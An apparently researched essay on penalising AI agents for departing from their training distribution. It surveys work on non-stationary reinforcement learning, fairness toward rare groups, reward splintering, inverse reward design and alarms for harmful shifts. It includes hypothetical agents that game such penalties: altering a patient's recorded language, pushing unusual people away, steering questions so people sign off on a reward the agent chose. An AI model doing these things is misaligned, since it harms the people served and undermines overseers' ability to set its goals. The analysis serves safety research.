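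How a test is built can affect the results as much as the passage of time. *Test of Time* (2025) made two sets of questions from the same scientific papers. On fill-in-the-blank questions taken directly from the text, most models did visibly worse on papers from after their training cutoff. This decline did not appear on multi-step questions that a language model had written from those papers. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) points out that performance can also decline because later data is harder, for instance because categories that were once well separated have come to overlap. Standard measures cannot distinguish this from a model going out of date.

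A designer who sees accuracy fall by ten points therefore doesn't know how far log Q has fallen, or whether the agent's behaviour needs to change. Monitoring can at least show that something has happened. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes tracking a model's reliability and how much it fluctuates over successive periods of deployment, and weighing each intervention's benefit against its cost.

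### Agents that plan for a changing world

Reinforcement learning has its own literature on changing, or non-stationary, environments. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) is an influential example. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an environment in which an agent acts.) The paper starts from the fact that nobody can obtain even one sample from the future, which is also why the clock in Armstrong's penalty fails. Its examples include a driving system whose tyres wear down and an automated medical system whose users change their behaviour.

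For each past episode, the Prognosticator algorithm estimates how well a candidate policy would have done by reweighting the data the agent recorded under the policy it was using at the time. It then fits a curve to those estimates, extends the curve into the future, and adjusts the policy to raise the forecast performance.

Fitting a straight line to past scores to forecast future ones can favour a policy that was worse at every point in the past. Suppose policy A would have scored 6, 6 and 6 in three past episodes, and policy B 1, 3 and 5. The line predicts 6 for A in the fourth episode and 7 for B, so the forecast favours B. The forecast is a weighted sum of the three scores, with weights of −2/3, 1/3 and 4/3. Because the first weight is negative, a lower score in the oldest episode raises a policy's forecast, other things being equal.

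The penalty uses Q, which pools the whole training period and ignores the order of events, so an agent that maximises log Q favours whatever was common during that period, even if it was already disappearing by the end. A penalty could instead compare the present with a forecast rather than the original data, though it would then be only as good as the forecast. For the hiring agent, a forecast based on rising pay would make $23 the expected offer.

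Chandak and colleagues tested Prognosticator on three simulated tasks: setting insulin doses for a diabetic patient whose sensitivity varies, recommending items to a user whose interests follow the seasons, and reaching a moving target. They compared it with one method that learns only from the newest data and another that gives all past data equal weight. When nothing changed, equal weighting did best on two of the three tasks. As the environment changed faster, both comparison methods deteriorated quickly on the recommendation task, and Prognosticator held up better. In the insulin task, only a version of Prognosticator designed to reduce random error kept its advantage. The team tried 2,000 combinations of settings for each algorithm in each environment and reported the best. They found Prognosticator especially sensitive to the setting that controls how much it explores.

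The method assumes that performance changes smoothly. Later work makes other assumptions. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) forecasts the environment itself and then finds a good policy for the forecast. This requires the agent to observe, at least roughly, the quantity that drives the change. *Wavelet Predictive Representations for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the task change at irregular times during an episode.

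*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) suggests that keeping an agent close to its training data is no substitute for this kind of adaptation. Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recordings, with no further trial and error. Many of its methods keep the policy near the recorded behaviour, much as a KL penalty keeps a chatbot near its starting model. Ada and colleagues trained agents on recordings from an unchanging environment, then shifted the agents' sensor readings by amounts taken from real time series. In a maze, for example, the agent's position reading would be some distance from its true position. The layout, the physics and the goal stayed the same.

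On the medium-sized maze, a policy trained to stay near its recordings averaged 10.0 on a normalised score. Forecasting the shift from past shifts and subtracting the forecast raised the score to 37.2. The full method, FORL, also used the agent's own movements and reached 74.1. An agent that walks three steps north and hits a wall, for example, must have started three steps south of one. On the large maze, a policy designed to withstand faulty readings scored 2.8 alone and 71.9 with FORL's corrections. Gains were smaller elsewhere, such as in a simulated kitchen, where the average rose from 13.8 to 21.3.

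If the penalty were computed from raw sensor readings, a badly calibrated sensor would make a familiar place look unfamiliar. Computing it from the corrected position would avoid this, since the agent is still in the maze it trained in. But a single reading can't show whether the sensor or the world has changed. Ada and colleagues could tell which had changed because they made sure only the sensors did.

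Old data can also hurt performance. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) describes an earlier algorithm that combines old recordings with new experience and can do worse than learning from new experience alone when the environment has changed a great deal. In the paper's analysis, the value of old data depends on both how much the environment has changed and how well the recordings cover the relevant situations. A penalty with a fixed weight doesn't adjust for either, so it pulls the agent towards the training data just as strongly when that data has stopped being useful.

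Chandak et al. and Ada et al. both assume that the agent's actions do not cause the changes. That is reasonable for tyre wear in a fleet or for the seasons, but less so for a recommender that shapes its users' tastes. A forecast of those tastes would include the recommender's own influence in the trend, and a penalty measured against that forecast would treat the recommender's past effects on people as ordinary change.

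## What happens when the people are not like those in training?

Armstrong noted that if all the humans in a training set share certain features, his penalty will also fall on humans who lack them. Unlike a new date, which affects everyone the agent deals with, an unfamiliar trait affects only the people who have it. The effect on them depends on whether designers use the penalty to score individuals or the make-up of a whole population. The examples of both designs use invented numbers, and nobody seems to have measured either effect in an agent with such a penalty. The nearest evidence comes from programs that flag unusual people or withhold uncertain predictions, and it applies here only by analogy.

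### Scoring each person

Suppose 5% of the people in the training set speak a minority language. Each speaker scores log 0.05, or about −3.0, and everyone else scores log 0.95, or about −0.05. With five independent traits, each shared by 5% of people, someone with all five scores about −15 and someone with none scores about −0.26. With seven such traits, the probability of having them all is below one in a billion. The humanoid robot in the earlier example had a probability of one in a billion, so the penalty would treat a person with all seven traits as even less familiar than the robot.

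Hardly anyone has all seven of seven rare traits, but when there are many such traits, most people have a few of them. With 50 independent traits at 5% each, only about 8% of people have none. Those people score −2.6, while the average over everyone is −9.9. An agent maximising this score would aim for a population made up entirely of people with no rare traits, much as the agent in the earlier example arranged to work only by day.

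Real traits often occur together. If language, religion, diet, dress and district always coincide, someone with all five should score −3.0. An estimator that treats the traits as independent gives −15. The same error multiplied the penalty for the broken vase.

None of this affects an agent that cannot influence whom it deals with. For a medical system that must treat the next patient, a rare trait cancels out of the additive formula, just as a new date does. But a trait that nobody in training had puts every treatment at the floor, so the penalty no longer protects the patient.

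When the agent can choose between people, the penalty for a trait no longer cancels out, because it differs between the options. Suppose the system has one appointment left, which would benefit a speaker of the minority language by 0.9 and another patient by 0.7. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the totals are 0.60 and 0.69, so the system gives the appointment to the other patient, who would benefit less. The system could also raise its total by about 0.29 by persuading a speaker to give up the language, or by changing the language in the patient's record.

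Whether the agent gains from someone's absence depends on how the designers combine the scores. If they sum R + 0.1 · log Q over everyone present, a happy person with all five rare traits contributes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the agent scores higher if that person leaves. A sad person with none of the traits contributes −0.03, so the agent scores higher with the sad person than with the happy one.

Adding up scores also makes the penalty depend on population size. No log probability is above zero, so each birth makes the total penalty larger and each death makes it smaller. If the designers average the scores instead, a new person lowers the average only if they score below it. But a newborn scores at the floor if the training set contained only adults, and a year later the oldest person in the training set is outside its support because no one in it was that old.

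Collecting more varied data helps. If none of 1,000 people had a trait and the designers add 50 who do, the trait's score rises from the floor to about −3.0. That is still well below the majority's score, and many combinations of traits will still be missing from the data.

### Scoring the mix of people

The alternative is to compare the shares of each group in the population with their shares in training. As long as 95% of people lack the trait and 5% have it, the penalty is zero and no individual costs the agent anything. If the shares move to 80% and 20%, the KL divergence is

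0.8 · log(0.8/0.95) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.05) ≈ 0.14

and the chi-squared divergence is about 0.47. In a town of 10,000, it would take 1,875 new arrivals with the trait to produce this change. The departure of 7,500 people without it would produce the same shares and the same penalty, whether the agent had driven them out or a flood had.

Births and deaths add no penalty if they leave the proportions unchanged. Migration and differing birth rates do add one, which gives the agent a reason to counteract them. The agent gains by keeping the group's members out or encouraging them to leave when the group's share is above 5%, and by attracting them when it is below 5%.

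These incentives are weaker than in the per-person design, because a penalty of 0.14 with a weight of 0.1 comes to only 0.014 points. They are also lopsided. The table compares ordinary KL divergence, which averages over the people now present, with reversed KL divergence, which averages over the people in training.

| Change from a 95/5 population | Ordinary KL | Reversed KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
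| The small group grows to 20% | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| The small group disappears | 0.05 | infinite |
| Robots replace half of each group | infinite | 0.69 |

Under ordinary KL, the penalty when the small group disappears is about a third of the penalty when it grows to 20%, because the average gives no weight to people who are no longer there. Reversing the formula protects the group, but the penalty is then only modest when half the population is robots, and robots were the reason for having a penalty. Adding the two penalties would rule out both outcomes, but the total would again be infinite if one person arrived with a trait absent from training.

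### Penalising presence and penalising treatment

Both designs penalise the world for containing certain people. A designer might only want the agent to be careful in how it treats them. The logarithm separates these two aims:

log Q(person, treatment) = log Q(person) + log Q(treatment | person)

The last term is the log probability of a treatment among people like this one. If 60% of such patients in training received a standard drug and 1% received an experimental one, the term is −0.5 for the standard drug and −4.6 for the experimental one. Designers can drop log Q(person) and keep only this term. The KL penalty for chatbots already does something similar, since it doesn't penalize unusual prompts.

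Dropping log Q(person) removes most of the incentive to avoid or change people. Some remains, because the agent still scores better with people whose usual treatment is easy to predict.

Small groups also remain at a disadvantage because there is less data about them. Suppose a treatment is right for one patient in 100 in every group. Among 950 majority patients, it will almost certainly have occurred at least once. Among 50 minority patients, there is about a 60% chance that it never did. If it never did, simple counting gives it a probability of zero, and the agent will avoid the treatment for minority patients who need it, even though the agent is not penalized for their presence.

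### How outlier detectors treat small groups

An outlier detector finds the records in a dataset that least resemble the rest, often so that someone can investigate them for fraud or abuse. The score it gives an outlier is much like a low log Q for a person.

In *FairOD*, Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020) tested a neural network that compresses and then reconstructs each record. Records with large reconstruction errors count as outliers. The team arranged the data so that the larger group outnumbered the smaller by four to one, and 5% of each group were true outliers: abusive tweets, credit-card customers behind on payments, or people earning over $50,000. They did not give the network the group labels. A detector that responded only to the true outliers would have flagged both groups at the same rate. The table also gives results for FairOD, the team's corrected version.

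| Data | Smaller group | Standard detector: larger / smaller group flagged (%) | FairOD: larger / smaller group flagged (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tweets | African-American dialect | 3.7 / 10.2 | 4.9 / 5.3 |
| Taiwanese credit-card customers | Aged 25 or under | 4.5 / 6.4 | 4.7 / 6.6 |
| 1994 US census | Women | 3.6 / 4.3 | 5.0 / 5.1 |

The standard detector flagged tweets in African-American dialect nearly three times as often as other tweets, and it was barely better than chance at finding abuse. Given one abusive and one ordinary tweet from the same group, it ranked the abusive one as more unusual about 57% of the time in the larger group and 55% in the smaller. In a separate simulation, Shekhar and colleagues started with two equal groups and gradually shrank one. The outlier scores of that group's members rose as it shrank.

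FairOD adds two terms to the training objective. The first penalises correlation between the outlier score and group membership. The second preserves the standard detector's ranking within each group, since a detector could otherwise equalise the groups' flagging rates by flagging people at random. The correction nearly closed the gap for tweets and census records but did not narrow it for young credit-card customers, even though Shekhar and colleagues describe the method as approaching parity across datasets. A similar correction to a distribution-shift penalty would require designers to name the groups during training, which is difficult because the penalty is meant to cover cases they did not anticipate.

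Checking one trait at a time can miss unfairness. *A Framework for Determining the Fairness of Outlier Detection* (Davidson and Ravi, 2020) gives an example in which a detector flags four people out of eight. Half of those flagged are women and half are married, just as in the whole group. But the four are all of the married men and all of the unmarried women.

Davidson and Ravi's test searches for a combination of protected traits that fits everyone a detector flagged and at most as many people it didn't flag. The test found such a combination for each of the five classic detectors they ran on census data, so protected traits could account for who was flagged. They did not measure whether the detectors flagged smaller groups more often.

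Equal group sizes would not solve the problem either. In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024), Ding, Xi and Akoglu simulated two groups of 1,000 people with equal rates of true outliers, then introduced one distortion at a time, such as removing up to 80% of one group or making its measurements noisier. All four detectors they tested, including FairOD, treated the groups unequally under some distortions, though the distortions that affected them most varied. Ding and colleagues point out that similar differences can occur without any fault in the data. If one group's values spread twice as widely around the same average, a penalty based on a single bell curve will on average be four times as large for that group, however many of its members are in the training set.

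*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (2024) studies classifiers trained on many examples of some categories and few of others. Out-of-distribution detectors for these classifiers tend to reject members of the rare categories and accept outsiders as members of the common ones. A penalty with this fault would apply to unusual humans and miss a robot that closely resembled a typical human.

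Overall error rates can hide all of this. *When Does Score Fusion Help?* (2026), a paper on camera and laser sensors, warns that a detector can meet an overall limit of 5% false alarms while having a much higher false alarm rate for some groups. In the extreme case, it could flag every member of a group that makes up 5% of the population and nobody else. The paper proposes a separate statistical limit for each group, but it only argues that this problem could occur and includes no measurements of people.

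### Systems that withhold a prediction

Selective classification is a closer parallel to caution about treatment. A selective classifier predicts only when its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise leaves the case to a person. Raising the threshold usually makes the remaining predictions more accurate on average.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested whether every group benefits when a model answers only the cases it is most confident about. They used five datasets in which an irrelevant clue usually goes with the right answer. In one, models judge whether one sentence follows from another, and negation words are the misleading clue. When the model answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy and from 77% to 95% for the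 next lowest, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

When the task was to identify hair colour in celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model abstained more. The model made many confident mistakes about this group, and abstention removes the least confident predictions first. Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that made the same number of correct and incorrect predictions overall but spread them without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse for the worst-served groups.

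In one of the datasets, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, and these patients are the most likely to be undiagnosed and untreated.

Abstention worked much better with models trained to be about equally accurate for every group, and it improved accuracy in all groups. The training method needs group labels, a limitation it shares with FairOD. A distribution-shift penalty also differs from these classifiers because it depends on familiarity rather than confidence. A model can be confident about a patient quite unlike those in its data, so a penalty on rarity might catch some of the errors that a confidence threshold misses.

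Later work has found similar gaps. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) tested abstention in predicting people's income. When the classifier abstained according to its uncertainty, the share of high earners it wrongly classed as low earners differed by 40 percentage points between white men and black women. A rule that also withheld predictions at high risk of being unfair reduced the largest gap between groups to 20 points.

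Passing a case to a person can also cause harm. In an online study described in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made decisions about written cases with an AI system that sometimes told them it was withholding its prediction. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from following bad AI advice but led the clinicians to miss more conditions. The increase in missed conditions appeared among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice before. If an agent defers more often for unusual patients, this problem will affect them more. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) adds that institutions could use uncertainty as a pretext for turning away people they would rather not serve.

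### When caution is justified

A defender of the penalty can reply that the agent should be more careful with people unlike those in its data, because the reward may be wrong for them. For example, an agent that judges happiness from facial expressions may mistake contentment for misery in someone with facial paralysis. Acting on that judgment with full confidence would be worse than holding back.

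Medical imaging provides some support for this. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) describes a model that predicts whether a chest X-ray is free of disease. The model wrongly cleared women and men at about the same rate in the dataset it was trained on. In a different dataset, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (2026), a review, cites work in which performance at detecting fluid around the lungs was 10.7–11.6% lower for Black patients than the average across groups.

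But women are not rare in hospital records. If half the training patients were women, log Q for sex would be −0.7 for both sexes, so a penalty based on it would not have reflected the larger error for women. A reward can also be accurate for a small group whose needs are the same as everyone else's. To find out where the reward is unreliable, designers have to measure its errors for each group, which requires data that is scarce for small groups.

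Even where the reward is unreliable, penalizing the agent for a person's presence doesn't address the problem. Suppose two treatments have rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, and each reward could be off by 0.05 in either direction for most patients, but by 0.3 for patients of an unfamiliar kind. The ranking is safe for most patients but could be wrong for the unfamiliar ones, so the agent has good reason to consult a doctor about them. Subtracting 0.3 from both rewards because the patient is unfamiliar doesn't change the ranking, and it gives the agent a reason to treat someone else instead.

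Another question is how much evidence the agent should need before it acts. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that confidence thresholds affect small subgroups most, and proposes withholding a yes-or-no prediction only when the data are strong enough to rule out both answers. Three past cases can seldom rule out either answer, so someone from a subgroup with only three would usually get a prediction, whereas a confidence threshold would tend to withhold one. That prediction would rest on very little evidence, which is more acceptable when a mistake is easy to reverse than when the agent is choosing a drug.

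## How can harmful departures be told from necessary ones?

A departure from training is necessary if the task or the world requires it, as with a new year or a patient older than any in the data. It is harmful if it makes the outcome worse by the true reward. Some departures are both, such as an epidemic, which does harm and can happen whatever the agent does. Others are neither, such as a new carpet in a house where a cleaning robot was trained. Designers would like a penalty that falls only on the harmful departures an agent can avoid. A penalty based on rarity can't do this, because an unprecedented cure can be as rare as an unprecedented disaster.

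Suppose an agent chooses treatments for a cancer. In its training data, patients lived if their tumours shrank and died if they didn't. Then a new drug becomes available. The probabilities below are invented.

| Outcome | In training | By the true reward | Q | log Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The usual drug shrinks the tumour and the patient lives | Common | Good | 0.1 | −2.3 |
| The usual drug fails and the patient dies | Common | Bad | 0.1 | −2.3 |
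| The new drug removes the tumour overnight and the patient lives | Rare | Good | 0.000000001 | −20.7 |
| The new drug removes the tumour overnight and the patient dies of liver failure | Rare | Bad | 0.000000001 | −20.7 |

Any penalty computed from Q alone, with or without a logarithm, is the same for the cure and the death. If the reward R depends only on the tumour, it is also the same for both, so the agent has no reason to prefer the cure. If R depends on survival, it is already higher for the cure, and the penalty doesn't affect the ranking.

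Rarity may still be a useful warning if most unprecedented changes are bad. Suppose that of 100 such changes, 90 would lose the agent one point each and 10 would gain it five points each. An agent that avoids all of them avoids losing 90 points and gives up 50. If the good changes are worth ten points each, it gives up 100 and would have done better with no penalty. The case for penalising rarity therefore depends on a guess about the number and size of the good and bad changes. An agent that searches for high scores will probably encounter a worse mix than chance would produce, because its search favours situations where R overstates the true reward. A designer needs other evidence about each change to do better than a guess.

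### When a reward has several readings

One kind of evidence is whether the reward still has a single clear meaning. Armstrong gives the example of an AI that interacts with people one at a time. After each interaction, the person clicks a button to say whether they are happy or disappointed, and the AI gets a reward of 1 for happy and 0 for disappointed. Later the AI starts to record whether each person smiled. It goes back over its old data and finds that smiles match the reward almost perfectly, so the reward might be for clicks, for smiles or for some mixture.

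So far this makes no difference, because whatever produces clicks also produces smiles. But a smiling person may leave without filling in the survey, and a bored one may click at random. Armstrong uses the term "reward splintering" for cases where several interpretations of a reward agree in training but later disagree. Many new features don't cause splintering. For example, if the AI learns to record whether people arrived in a good mood, it can predict their clicks better, but it has no new reason to doubt what the reward is for.

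Armstrong also proposes a way to measure the disagreement. Each candidate reading r gets a weight

f(r) = exp(−d − c)

where d is how far r departs from the reward on the labelled training data and c is how complicated r is. Let m(r) be the highest expected value of r that the AI could achieve if it maximised r alone. The divergence is then

Σ f(r) · m(r) − m(Σ f(r) · r)

The first part adds up what the AI could achieve on each reading if it pursued that reading alone. The second part is the most it could achieve with one policy that pursues the weighted mix. The difference is never negative, because no policy can do better on a reading than that reading's best policy.

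With invented numbers, suppose the AI has three ways to behave.

| Behaviour | People who click "happy" | People who smile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helping people | 80% | 80% |
| Pestering people until they click | 100% | 10% |
| Telling jokes instead of helping | 20% | 100% |

Suppose the two readings have a weight of 0.5 each. If helping is the only option, as it was in training, the AI can reach 0.8 on either reading and on the mix, so the divergence is zero. Once pestering and jokes become possible, the AI could reach 1 on either reading separately. On the mix, helping is still the best option at 0.8, compared with 0.55 for pestering and 0.6 for jokes, so the divergence is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Armstrong proposes that the AI conclude that its reward has splintered when the divergence passes some threshold.

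This criterion can separate the two outcomes of the new cancer drug. "The tumour shrinks" and "the patient lives" both fit the training data. The overnight cure satisfies both readings, but the outcome in which the patient dies of liver failure satisfies only the first. The criterion also works for the speaker of a minority language who lost an appointment under the per-person penalty, since "the patient recovers" means the same for that patient as for anyone else. For someone with facial paralysis, smiles and clicks don't match, so the AI does have a reason to be careful.

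New dates are harder because the reading "happy clicks count until December 31, and disappointed clicks count afterwards" fits every example from before the new year. Only the complexity term reduces its weight. If this reading is five units more complicated than the plain one, its weight is smaller by a factor of about 150 and it hardly affects the divergence. The new year then triggers no alarm, provided there aren't too many such readings and the AI's measure of complexity penalises them.

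Like log Q, the measure covers only distinctions represented in the AI's model. If the model has no feature for survival, every reading concerns the tumour, so the divergence is zero and the measure misses the liver failure. It also takes a lot of computation, because the AI has to work out the best policy for every reading.

### Caution only where the readings disagree

Armstrong suggests two responses to splintering. The AI can become cautious, for example by preferring outcomes that are acceptable under every plausible interpretation. Or it can ask people for more information, ideally with the question that best distinguishes between interpretations that fit the data well but are hard to satisfy together. Where the interpretations agree, it carries on as normal. Armstrong argues that other cautious designs have a setting for how careful the AI should be but no good guide to when it should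 be more careful, and that splintering provides one.

Asking people is less reliable if the AI is capable enough to predict their answer to each question, because it could then choose its own reward by choosing what to ask, and get people to sign off on it. Armstrong proposes that people label some questions as manipulative and others as honest, and that the AI prefer questions like the honest ones. He concedes that an AI could eventually become capable enough to determine those labels too.

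A commenter on Armstrong's proposal objected that it links changes in the environment too closely with changes in the model. Suppose a classifier trained only on pictures of black cats and white dogs has learned to tell them apart by colour. It will misclassify a white cat because the environment has changed, although its own features and probabilities are the same as before. An AI that adds a feature for smiles has changed its model, and its environment may not have changed at all. Armstrong asked why the difference mattered if the same remedies might work for both. The commenter answered that it affects prevention. Designers can improve the environment or detect that it has moved away from training, but they may have to redesign the learning system to prevent dangerous changes in the model. The commenter agreed that once either problem has occurred, the remedies could be much the same,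 such as switching the agent off.

The cat example shows how a changed environment can go undetected by both kinds of check. A classifier whose only feature is colour has one interpretation of "cat", so a white cat causes no disagreement. The white cat's log Q would not be low either, because white animals were common in training.

### Treating the designed reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned a similar idea into an algorithm. The robot treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence about the true reward, and interprets it in the context of the environment she had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward doesn't account for lava.

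The method assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that produce good behaviour in the training environment. In symbols,

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

where V is the expected true reward of a robot that follows the proxy in training, and β sets how skilled a designer the method assumes. Bayes' rule turns this around to give a posterior, which is a probability for each possible true reward given the proxy. Rewards here are weighted sums of features, such as the number of grass cells the robot crosses. Since the training map has no lava, every path there crosses zero lava cells, and the lava weight makes no difference to V. The proxy therefore carries no information about that weight. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for lava is the same as the prior.

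The robot also has to use this uncertainty when it plans. If it maximises the average reward over the posterior, it acts as though the average weights were certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample possible true rewards and choose the path whose worst-case reward is highest. Suppose each step costs one point, the direct path takes four steps and crosses one lava cell, and the detour takes eight steps. The lava weight could be −10, 0 or 10, with equal probability. On average the direct path scores −4 and the detour −8, so a robot that maximises average reward crosses the lava. In the worst case the direct path scores −14 and the detour still scores −8, so a risk-averse robot takes the detour.

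The experiments used grid worlds with a training map of 70% dirt and 30% grass, and a test map that was 5% lava. In one version, the robot had a feature for lava that the designer had never needed to think about. In another, it had two sensors whose readings matched on every terrain in training, but lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The risk-averse robot headed for a target that registered as the target on both sensors. In both versions, the risk-averse robot entered lava less often than a robot that took the proxy literally.

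Two harder versions had no lava feature. Instead, the robots observed 50 numbers for each cell, whose distribution depended on the terrain. When the proxy was a linear function of those numbers, the results were similar to those of the easier versions. When the designer first used a classifier to sort cells into dirt, grass and target, both robots did worse. The classifier had no category for lava and sometimes labelled it as the target.

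Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot also avoids good surprises, "like a giant pot of gold". If gold replaces the lava in the example above, the arithmetic stays the same and the robot still takes the detour. So for a feature that never varied in training, worst-case planning can't distinguish good changes from harmful ones any better than log Q can. It does better with features that varied together in training. If both sensors report a new surface as dirt, they don't disagree, so the robot can cross it.

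Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which option has the best worst case. In the team's preliminary comparison, the average features of the training environment worked best. An uncertain robot using this reference point defaults to reproducing what it would have encountered in training, much as it would under a distribution-shift penalty. The team thinks this reference point worked because the training and test maps were so similar, which might not be true for an agent working years after its training.

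The method is also hard to scale up, because it has to solve a planning problem during inference, and it works only if its set of linear rewards includes a reasonable approximation of the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that follow-up questions to the designer will be essential. Like Armstrong's proposal, such questions would let the robot learn that gold is good instead of avoiding it forever.

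### A change in inputs or a change in outcomes

A different approach is to check whether the system's performance has fallen. What a fall means depends on the earlier distinction between covariate shift and concept drift, which a formula makes precise. Let X be the inputs, such as a patient's age and symptoms, and Y the correct answer, such as the diagnosis. The probability of seeing both together is

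P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

Covariate shift changes only P(X). Concept drift, also called concept shift, changes P(Y | X).

Suppose a diagnostic model is wrong about 2% of patients under 60 and 10% of older ones. If the share of older patients rises from 20% to 50%, the overall error rate rises from 3.6% to 6%, although no patient's correct diagnosis has changed. The same covariate shift would do no harm if the model were equally accurate at all ages. A penalty on unfamiliar patients would be the same in both cases, and it would miss concept drift, where the correct diagnosis changes for patients who look familiar.

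Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that an alarm should depend on whether a shift is harmful, not on its type. Real shifts often mix types. During a flu season, for instance, the number of cases changes, and mutations and partly effective vaccines can also change the symptoms. Many earlier tests raised an alarm at any change in the data, which can lead to delays and expensive retraining when the change is harmless.

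### Alarms for falling performance

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test compares a model's error before and after deployment. Before deployment, it uses examples with known correct answers to calculate an upper bound on the model's normal error. After deployment, it updates a lower bound on the model's running average error as correct answers become known. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the designer's chosen tolerance. If the normal error is 10% and the margin for sampling error is 2.5 points, the upper bound is 12.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the test raises an alarm when the lower bound passes 17.5%.

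The designer also sets a limit on the probability that the test will ever raise a false alarm. Unlike the limit in an ordinary test, this one holds however long the test runs and however often someone checks it. In a simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas recomputed a standard bound with a permitted error rate of 10% as data arrived, and its error rate soon exceeded 10%. Their own bound stayed within the limit. The guarantee requires a bounded measure of error and independent cases, but no assumption about how the distribution changes.

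They also tried the test on images. A network trained on clean handwritten digits received digits that were blurred, displaced or crossed by a zigzag line. With a tolerance of 10 points, only displacement was consistently harmful, although to a human it is arguably the mildest of the three changes. In a second experiment, they added three thicknesses of artificial fog to small photographs, and only the thickest was consistently harmful. An alarm for unfamiliarity could have gone off in every case, since all these images departed from the training data, but only some of the changes consistently hurt the model's performance.

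The test needs correct answers for at least some of the cases, though they can arrive late. For a medical prediction, they might come months after the patient has gone home.

### Doing without correct answers

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, designed a test called Detectron that needs no correct answers for the new data. It resembles a check for reward splintering. The test trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed one on the training data and to disagree with it as much as possible on the new cases. If the training data covers such cases well, the new classifiers can rarely disagree with the deployed one without losing accuracy on the training data. If they can disagree easily, the training data did not determine the answers. The test compares their rate of disagreement with the rate on fresh cases from the training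 distribution.

Detectron works with very little data. On heart-disease records from different countries' health systems, its better version detected the shift 45% of the time from 10 patients, 88% from 20 and 100% from 50. The best competing methods reached 15%, 51% and 98%. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) also reports that Detectron performs best on samples of fewer than 100.

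But Detectron's 5% limit on false alarms applies only when there has been no shift, so it does not limit alarms for shifts that are real but harmless. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained a model on light-skinned celebrities, the test quickly raised an alarm at pictures of people who were not light-skinned. They warn that such alarms could keep a model out of a hospital and leave its patients with worse care. They also point out that covariate shift is the only kind of shift anyone can identify without correct answers.

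*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the correct answers with a second model's predictions of the first model's errors. These predictions can be quite poor, as long as they separate most of the large errors from the small ones. The test tracks the share of cases with a predicted error above a threshold and raises an alarm when that share grows too much.

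The guarantee against false alarms then requires that cases the second model wrongly flags, where the first model's error is actually small, be no more common in deployment than before. Amoukou and colleagues say that this assumption won't always hold exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings. A new group of patients could violate it if the first model diagnosed them well but the second model predicted large errors for them.

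The method was tested on US census data. For each state, a model was trained on 2014 records to predict who earned more than $50,000, then applied to other states and years. The shift began at observation 3,300. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average at observation 3,727, and about 2% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected only 1%.

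A few correct answers can remove the need for such an assumption. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, used one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. A second model supplied answers for the unlabelled cases, and the method used the labelled ones to estimate and correct that model's bias. The limit on false alarms holds no matter how inaccurate the second model is, but a less accurate model delays the alarm.

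### Alarms come after the harm

Zhang and colleagues' results also show how long a model can perform badly before an alarm. In one experiment, they gradually added noise to images, and the average error passed the permitted level at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a test that used only the labelled cases raised one at about step 800. A test with no labels raised no alarm during the experiment. In another experiment, a small language model began to receive harder questions at step 200. Its average error passed the permitted level at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500. The model received 16 questions per step, so the alarm came about 4,800 questions after the change.

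Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period of deployment. Suppose the limit on a model's average error rate is 10%, and the model has been wrong in 5% of its first 1,000 cases when its error rate jumps to 25%. The running average doesn't reach the limit until 333 cases later, by which time the model has made about 83 more mistakes, instead of the 17 expected at its old rate. Confirming statistically that the average has passed the limit then takes further cases. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) uses a different method and finds that the less harmful a shift is, the longer the expected delay.

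Averaging over everyone can also hide harm to a small group, as it does with false alarms. If 5% of patients belong to a group whose error rate rises from 5% to 45%, the overall rate rises by only two points, within a five-point tolerance.

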